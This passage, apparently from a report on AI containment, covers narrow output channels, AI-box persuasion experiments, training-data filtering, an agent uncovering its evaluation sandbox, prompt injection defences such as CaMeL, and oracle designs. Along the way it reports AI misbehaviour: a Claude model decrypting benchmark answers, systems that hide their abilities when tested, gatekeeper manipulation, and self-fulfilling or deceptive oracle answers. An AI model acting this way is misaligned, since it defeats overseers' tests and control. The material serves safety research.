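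Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply make it impossible to steal the weights without a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. He also warned that the limits do not stop an attacker who controls the servers from using the model where it is. A few kilobytes of the right output may be worth more to that attacker than the weights.

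### Whether a leakproof box would be useless

Chalmers wanted his simulated worlds to be leakproof, but then argued that a truly leakproof box is either impossible or pointless. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them in some way. At the very least, they must be able to observe it.
2. When they observe it, information leaves the box.
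3. The people who built the box can open it.
4. A system far more intelligent than people, with some understanding of human psychology, could send out information that would make them open it.

A useful box would therefore fail to hold such a system if it tried to get out. Chalmers imagined the system telling its makers about the diseases it could cure and the people who would die in the coming days if it stayed inside. Even without conversation, a system that knew enough about its observers could behave, within its own world, in ways that would lead them to release it, so Chalmers also wanted to limit what such a system learns about people.

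The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is the weak point because it assumes that any channel can carry enough information to persuade someone. An answer of *n* bits can be only one of 2ⁿ messages. If the operators decide in advance how to respond to each message, the system can only choose among those responses, and one answer can do no more harm than the worst of them.

Suppose researchers have two drug candidates, can test only one this year and would be content to test either. They ask a boxed system which is more promising. A dishonest answer could delay their work by a year, but it could not let the system escape. If they asked whether it was safe to connect the system to the internet, a one-bit answer would be enough to cause a disaster. So the channel has to be narrow, and every possible answer has to lead to an acceptable outcome. Repeated questions weaken this protection,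 because thirty yes-or-no answers can select any of about a billion courses of action, and nobody will have checked that all of them are acceptable.

One bit of output can be very useful if a trustworthy program checks the system's work. A boxed system could write a long mathematical proof and pass it to a simple checking program, which would report only whether the proof was correct. If it was, the researchers would learn that the theorem was true without reading anything the system wrote. They would still depend on the checker having no flaw that a specially written proof could exploit.

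The ten-question method gives some measure of how useful a narrow channel can be. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small model, attempt a problem, ask the stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revise its answer. The method corrected 23–72% of the answers Haiku had got wrong alone on easier sets of problems, and 7–38% on harder ones. Opus's ten replies carried ten bits in total, while its full answer to a competition mathematics problem typically takes about 18,000.

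These percentages overstate what the ten bits contributed. On the easier problems, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the benefit came from having to check its work. Opus's answers mattered more on the harder problems, where the method corrected fewer mistakes. Asking a hundred questions instead of ten helped only slightly and inconsistently. The main obstacle was that Haiku often asked about the wrong things, such as each step of a solution whose starting point was mistaken.

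A narrow channel is therefore useful for some purposes, so Chalmers's argument does not apply to all of them. It applies much better to the work that people now give to AI agents. The corrected billing program from earlier sections, for example, is a file that will run on the company's computers. Even a twenty-line change can take too many forms to list in advance, and its effects depend on details that a tired reviewer could miss. Chalmers still thought imperfect boxes were worth building. He expected them to work at least initially, while the systems inside were not yet far beyond their makers.

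### The gatekeeper as a channel

A gatekeeper is the person who reads a boxed system's output and could release the system. In Lampson's terms, the gatekeeper is part of a legitimate channel, because the box has to let information reach this person. From there the information can go anywhere, even if the software has no flaws.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this from 2002 onwards in a series of role-plays. He played a boxed AI and exchanged typed messages with a gatekeeper, played by another person, who won by not letting the AI out. Yudkowsky persuaded some gatekeepers to release him, even though, as Babcock and colleagues note, they had a financial incentive to refuse. Other people later repeated the result.

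The role-plays disprove the claim that no sensible person would ever open the box, since a person did so when an ordinary human asked. But they are weak evidence of how often this would happen. By his own account, Yudkowsky won three of five games. The players were volunteers interested in the question, and even with a random sample of five, that result would be compatible with any success rate from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell which arguments worked or whether they would work on someone with real responsibility. The gatekeepers knew that nothing would happen if they gave in, but they also faced a human player with none of the abilities that make people worry about a superintelligence.

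Babcock and colleagues concluded from this evidence that people should not have two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence, and that above a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. No one could say where those levels were.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since compared the persuasiveness of leading AI models with that of several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

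| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had two sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a second experiment, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

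Limiting the AI's output eliminated its lead. The unrestricted models wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups that number was closely correlated with how persuasive the conversations were. Accuracy mattered less, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. Judging by these results, limiting the length and speed of a boxed system's messages would make it about 30% less persuasive, but still as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater.

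The fourth experiment measured an action, how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment, its effect on a new donation was undetectable. The fading would do little to keep a boxed AI contained, because the AI would have to persuade its gatekeeper only once.

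AI persuasion is much weaker when it has to stay hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended the study with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

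Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference, since 40% of the covert group never saw the policy mentioned. But the people whose conversations offered the most chances to bring up the policy were no more persuaded than the rest. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on the policy, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

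These results support a rule that gatekeepers should not discuss release with the system at all. A system allowed to talk only about its assigned work would have to work persuasion into that talk, as the covert chatbot did, and a second person reading the transcripts might notice. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that any chatbot's covert persuasion has to appear in what it writes, so outside auditors can look for it. However, they deliberately gave their chatbot a restrained instruction and had not trained it to persuade. A tiny average effect could also hide a large effect on a few people, and a boxed system has to persuade only one gatekeeper to be released.

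Neither experiment put participants in a gatekeeper's position. They had no duty to refuse, no training and little to lose by changing their minds, and moving 13 points on a scale of agreement is a much smaller step than breaking a rule at work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the closest evidence on preparation. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a brief warning that AI models can be told to persuade, and may present facts selectively, reduced the change in people's beliefs by about 48%. Proper training might work better. But the warned participants were still about half as persuadable as the others, and they were talking to current models, not the superintelligence Chalmers had in mind.

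A gatekeeper also has to succeed every time. If each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in 1,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring two gatekeepers to agree would reduce it to about 0.1% if they decided independently. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. But two people who read the same argument do not decide independently. Choosing them from different backgrounds may not help much, because the AI's lead over human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined.

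## Restricting what a system takes in

Limiting what an AI system takes in can serve three aims. The first is to hide facts about its confinement and the people who run it. Chalmers wanted to limit what his simulated systems learned about people, because a system that knows its observers can manipulate them more easily. The second is to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from a system that might pass it on. The third is to keep outsiders from steering an agent with instructions planted in what it reads. These aims call for different measures, because a model learns most of what it knows during training but usually encounters planted instructions and clues about its confinement while it works.

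### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the text of a vast collection of documents. Developers can filter out documents on a dangerous subject before this stage begins. Afterwards, they can also train the model to refuse certain questions, or use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, filtering has an advantage over a sandbox because what the model never learned is missing from every copy, while a sandbox restricts only the copy inside it.

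An attacker with the weights can still try to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of texts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well filtering withstands this. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. In the first stage of their filter, a simple program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from papers on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small model trained to recognise hazardous texts judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and deleted every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

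The test questions covered biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to assess each possible answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, over ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining.

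Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this attack would still cost less than $100 in computing time for an attacker who already had the right texts. Getting the texts may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects best against people who have neither the knowledge nor a good collection of documents about it.

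### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

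Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the deleted documents to train the model away from the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of roughly this form:

θ ← θ + *c*η∇L

Here L is the model's loss on the deleted medical documents, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. An ordinary training step subtracts the gradient to improve predictions, so adding it makes them worse. In a model with 113 million parameters, suppression tripled the amount of medical text an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model. With about a billion parameters, it raised the amount twentyfold, from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train that model.

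The type of model matters too. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and restoring that performance also cost more, though it cost only about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

Filtering also depends on separating a dangerous subject from useful ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that one filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts, which come from few documents, better than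 general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, filtering limits what a model knows but does little to replace alignment.

### Whether a system can recover what is missing

A model can recover a fact filtered out of its training data by looking it up. O'Brien and colleagues gave models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a research paper that contained the answer, and the models trained on filtered data did well. An agent that can search the web may therefore find what the filter removed. Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that disrupts a model's processing of a subject, made models worse at using the summaries. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the summaries.

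O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can search for the information themselves may gain little from a model that repeats it. They would gain more from one that could also turn it into a workable plan. A model's ability to use knowledge it was not trained on can also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database containing that knowledge only for users it trusts.

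A capable system might also infer a missing fact from others. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no single document had done so and the model did no written reasoning. The paper presents this as a possible obstacle to controlling what models know. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found something similar in Evo 2, a model of genomes whose developers had left many viruses out of its training data. Even without fine-tuning, researchers could use its activations to predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data.

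Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested harder discoveries in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They used unlearning to make three models forget 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, then set problems that required the forgotten algorithm and let the models write and test programs. Without hints, the models recovered 11 of the algorithms between them, and their successes were mostly on simple ones. With a step-by-step explanation in words, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once, and their average success rates rose from about 30–35% to just over 70%.

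These results probably understate what a leading system could do, because the three models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues mention AI systems that have found algorithms better than the best human designs for some tasks. But unlearning may have left traces of the algorithms it was meant to remove, which would have made recovering them easier than inventing them.

Whether reasoning can replace a missing fact also depends on the fact. A sufficiently good reasoner could reinvent an algorithm, because the description of a problem can contain everything needed to find it. But no amount of reasoning will reveal a random password to a system that has seen nothing connected with it. Much dangerous scientific knowledge falls between these cases, because it depends on the results of experiments but related results may hint at them. Filtering should therefore work best for arbitrary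 details and worst for ideas that follow from what the model still knows.

### Hiding the confinement from the system

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studied how much an agent could learn about its own confinement. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all network access except the internal connections it needed to use language models.

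OpenClaw identified the institute from labels left in network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in another setting. It also identified the company that supplied the computers and worked out how part of the internal system fitted together. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models the institute had fine-tuned, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate timeline of research themes. After each round the researchers removed or hid some of the clues, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

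The experiment tested what an agent can find when asked to look, so it doesn't measure how often agents would look unprompted. Anthropic reports an unprompted case in which a Claude model identified the benchmark it was taking and used this to decrypt the answers. Such discoveries can help a system find weak points in its sandbox. They can also spoil a test, because a system that recognises that it is being tested may behave unusually well or deliberately hide its abilities. OpenClaw concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about the institute's work.

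Removing every clue may not help, because AISI warns that an empty environment can itself suggest a test. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 10% of an agent's jobs are tests, that half of all tests take place in bare environments, and that only 1% of real jobs do. If the agent finds itself in a bare environment, the probability that it is in a test is:

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

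To hide a test, researchers have to make it resemble real work, with old files, half-finished projects and plausible colleagues. Inventing a company takes many consistent details, and copying a real one puts real people's information in the sandbox. Developers could instead make real workplaces as bare as the tests, but agents would then lack much of what they need to work. For security alone, a better approach is to build a sandbox that holds even if the agent knows exactly how it works. That would not solve the problem for tests, because their results can depend on what the agent believes.

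### Why planted instructions work

Prompt injection exploits the way a language model receives its input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any files or web pages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers can show where each part begins, but these are also tokens, and only training makes the model treat text after one marker as an order and text after another as information. If a web page includes the sentence "Send this file to the following address", the model therefore processes that sentence together with the user's request.

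Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They solved it by sending their own commands to the database separately from the customer's data, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. An ordinary language model doesn't have separate inputs for commands and data.

With no defence, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed about half of the standard planted instructions in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection. Training can greatly reduce this rate. Anthropic reports that, in another benchmark, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt their approach over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. Filters that screen the input have a similar weakness. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar cites a study in which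 human attackers got past all 12 defences they tested. McKerchar also cites Google's finding that malicious prompt injection attempts on public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) deals with this problem by changing the software around the model instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack. It builds on an earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model plans the work and another reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *ToolFence* (2026) describe how CaMeL works. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find the total in a supplier's latest invoice and email it to the accounts department.

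1. A planning model reads the worker's request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the total, email the total to accounts.
2. A restricted interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the total. This model has no tools, so an instruction planted in the invoice cannot make it send an email.
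4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. If the program combines the total with other data, the result carries the restrictions of both.
5. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it checks these records against a security policy. The policy might, for example, forbid sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

The resulting guarantee has two parts. The first, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent can use tools only as set out in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but cannot add a new one. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

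CaMeL limits what planted text can make an agent do, but the agent can still pass on false information. A dishonest supplier could trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong total, which would then go to accounts. If the plan were to send the total to whatever address the invoice gave, the supplier could also choose the recipient, unless the policy prevented it.

### What the separation costs

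In Google DeepMind's own evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL tended to reduce performance less with more capable models, and only modestly with the strongest. *ToolFence* reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter the input or add instructions.

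This restriction is likely to hinder an agent more when it has to decide what to do next from what it reads. When the agent repairs the billing program, the error message from one test determines which file it should open. A planning model that cannot see the message would have to plan for every likely fault in advance. CaMeL fits the invoice task much better, because the worker's request already determines the steps.

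The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave separate CaMeL protection to three agents, one that read a database, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated the other two. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database reached the coordinating agent as untrusted data, but that agent included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider. Although each agent followed its own plan, the system as a whole did not keep instructions separate from data.

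Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all of these attacks but did not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The experiments used no security policies, so they tested only control-flow integrity.

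In May 2026, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the earlier two-model design, citing Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's agent as examples. McKerchar recommends assuming that an attacker will sometimes take control of the model and limiting the damage from outside it. An agent is most exposed to data theft if it can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the usual route for theft, but many useful jobs need all three.

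### When the user delivers the attack

All of these defences assume that the user's own request is safe. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the harmful prompt came from a deceived employee. That same prompt led to stolen credentials in 24 of 25 runs, which shows how reliably it worked once someone had entered it, but not how often employees would fall for such an email.

Anthropic's screening missed the theft because the user had asked for it, and the company says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. A cruder screen could reject every request that mentions credentials, but developers often have good reasons to ask for help with them. CaMeL's planning model would also have treated the harmful step as part of a trusted request and could have included it in the plan. A policy against sending credentials outside the company could still have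 stopped the theft, but that is a limit on outputs. To screen requests by their true author, a system would need a way to tell whose instructions the employee was passing on.

The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When staff shared it in Anthropic's internal chat, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. Getting the prompt to an agent had previously required deceiving an employee, but now an agent could read it directly. The staff therefore added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so they could tell whether any agent had picked it up.

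## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

The phishing prompt could steal credentials only because the agent that received it could run commands and use the network. An oracle, an AI system built only to answer questions, has no such tools, so a planted instruction can at most corrupt an answer. With an oracle, people could use a very capable system and still make every decision and take every action themselves.

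Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares oracles with genies, sovereigns and tools. A banking regulator could ask an oracle how likely a particular bank is to fail within three months. A genie carries out a command, such as "keep this bank open", and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has a broad standing goal, such as a stable financial system, and decides for itself how to pursue it. A tool is software like a spreadsheet or a route planner, which calculates and displays a result but pursues no goal.

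A regulator might not be able to tell an oracle from a tool, since both display an estimate on a screen. But an oracle may be a goal-directed system that can act only by answering questions, and such a system might choose its answers for the effects they would have.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that an oracle should still be much easier to make safe than a system that acts. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a system that acts to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Specifying those two requirements takes far less information than specifying anybody's values.

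The paper also suggests ways to catch a dishonest oracle. People could thoroughly check a random sample of its answers, choosing the sample only after it has answered so that it cannot predict which answers they will test. They could also put the same question to several differently built oracles that cannot communicate, since a lie would go undetected only if all of them happened to give the same one. Neither check would catch an answer that is accurate but harmful.

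### How an answer changes the world

Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. If the regulator publishes a low forecast, depositors stay calm and the chance remains 5%. If the regulator publishes a high one, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct, but the 99% forecast would be self-fulfilling.

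Suppose the designers train the oracle for accuracy, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. The expected penalty for a correct forecast of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. An oracle that minimised its penalty would forecast 99% and ruin the bank, because ruin is easier to predict than survival. It could do this without lying or having a goal of harming the bank.

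Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. They add that when several predictions would each come true if announced, even a system that only predicts can in effect choose among them.

An oracle's answers might also manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions, a problem that Bostrom raised and the writer Gwern lists in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. For example, a regulator might gradually stop asking whether a bank will survive the year and start asking whether it will open on Monday.

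### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would be safe however intelligent the oracle was. They assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, that the oracle could find this answer, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would always give that answer.

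Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For the bank, it would work like this:

1. The regulator asks for the probability that the bank will fail within three months, and the oracle gives an answer, *o*.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose it does so 1% of the time.
3. If it does not erase the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0. Only then does the regulator read the answer.
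4. If it does erase the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits three months, records whether the bank failed and gives the oracle its reward.

The reward is:

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the process erases the answer and 0 if it does not, while *F* is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a rule that gives the highest expected score to a forecast equal to the expected value of *F*. Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* produces such a rule:

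*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the score is 2*Fo* − *o*². If the answer disappears unread, there is no panic and the bank has a 5% chance of failing, so the expected score is 0.1*o* − *o*². This is highest, at 0.0025, when *o* is 5%. A forecast of 99% would score about −0.88, because the panic that would have made it true happens only if people read the answer, and the oracle is scored only when they don't. An answer designed to get the oracle released earns nothing either, because by the time anyone reads it, the oracle has already finished with a reward of 0.

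Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A public forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on forecasts that nobody saw, but not on public ones. A public forecast of 10.5 for this company would have come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), but training did not reward the network for making it.

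A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. That suits a regulator who is deciding whether to step in at a bank and wants to know how the bank would do if left alone. The prediction is less useful when the outcome depends mainly on how people react to it.

The design also needs a way to score answers that nobody reads. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody sees the answer. The automatic scoring system must withstand manipulation, because it is the only thing a rewarded answer can still affect.

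The protection can fail if, after an erasure, the regulator puts the same question to a second oracle and publishes its answer. If the first oracle anticipated this, it would predict a world in which depositors do read a forecast, and self-fulfilling predictions would again be possible. The regulator therefore has to go without a forecast for about one question in every hundred. Learning is also slow, because at this rate the oracle would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

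### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The operators list *N* answers they consider safe, and the oracle picks one. Its choice conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, provided the operators have closed covert channels such as the timing of the reply.

Suppose the regulator oversees eight banks, can inspect only one this month, and asks which is weakest. The answer conveys three bits. A suitable reward is:

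*R*(*o*) = (*N* − *r*(*o*)) / (*N* − 1)

Here *r*(*o*) is the rank of the chosen bank, with 1 for the weakest. Naming the weakest bank earns 1, naming the third weakest earns 5/7, or about 0.71, and naming the strongest earns 0. The worst an answer can do is send the inspectors to the wrong bank.

This holds only if the regulator keeps the answer secret. If the name became public, depositors would withdraw their money from whichever bank the oracle had named, so any of the eight answers could become correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the answer with the highest expected reward is the same as it would be if the oracle had left the reply blank. The regulator could come close to this by ranking the banks on the state of their accounts on the day of the question, which the answer cannot change.

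It isn't obvious how to score the answers to some questions. If the oracle chooses one research project from a list, nobody knows how well the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the chosen project along with one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did than the random one. The judges can decide for themselves what counts as better.

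The reward must also cover only one answer at a time, since answers that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Using several oracles creates a similar risk. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits, but the operators trust only messages of up to five bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can judge either half until both have arrived, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. The safe procedure is to verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

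A list of acceptable answers limits an oracle whatever its motives, so it is containment in the strict sense. The counterfactual oracle relies on an incentive, which works only if the system cares about the reward exactly as its designers defined it, and training does not guarantee that. A system that had picked up some other goal could pursue it through the 99 answers in 100 that people read. Combining the designs would reduce this risk. For example, if a counterfactual oracle could answer only in whole percentages from 0 to 100, each forecast would convey at most about 6.7 bits.

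### The boxed myopic agent

Many useful questions take a conversation to answer, which neither of these designs allows. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that does, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It is myopic because it tries to maximise its reward only within the current episode, a conversation with a fixed maximum number of steps.

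An operator sits with the computer in a sealed room. At each step BoMAI displays text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after step 40 and give it control of a power station. BoMAI loses up to 60 points of reward, and the episode's rewards are final by the time the operator reaches the power station. As long as no information can leave the closed room, BoMAI cannot affect the outside world early enough to gain by it, so it would have no reason to seek power there even if it knew how to get it.

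BoMAI also has to learn how to be useful, so in some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions. These episodes become rarer as BoMAI has less to learn from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument that the sealed room removes the incentive. BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from, and its experience fits more than one explanation. The reward might be the number the operator types, or the number the computer's memory holds later. Nobody has ever tampered with the memory, so both explanations have always made the same predictions. But if BoMAI believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would eventually change the memory.

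Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving each possible model of the world a starting weight proportional to:

β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where 0 < β < 1

Here ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs to compute what happens during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, so it should need more memory than a model of the room alone. If β is 0.1, ten extra cells make a model's starting weight ten billion times smaller.

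The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious rests mainly on two assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers. To make sure of this, BoMAI has to consider an enormous range of models, including one that simulates the entire world, so no real computer could run it.
- Every sufficiently accurate model in which outside influence could pay off needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence, which is that successful programs on a set of standard learning tasks used more memory in larger environments.

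They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, a small enough β makes it arbitrarily likely that BoMAI will *eventually* plan only with models in which influencing the outside world earns it nothing. The theorem does not cover how long this takes or what happens before then. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. That seems plausible, particularly as the mentor can demonstrate it, but it is not part of the proof.

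The operator has to give BoMAI its reward before leaving the sealed room. This timing makes BoMAI safe, but it also makes it a poor forecaster of bank failures, because the operator can't wait in the room for three months to see what happens to the bank. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to give an analysis that convinces the operator, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues regard such deception as a fault that people can fix by trial and error. For example, operators who have discovered a mistake could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. This works for research ideas, but is less reassuring if acting on bad advice could do irreversible harm.

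### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke, like Cohen and colleagues, start with a system that maximises reward and try to remove its reasons to interfere with the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, instead wants to build a system with no goals of its own, which he and his colleagues called Scientist AI in a 2025 proposal. The system has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They propose using it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on building more advanced AI safely.

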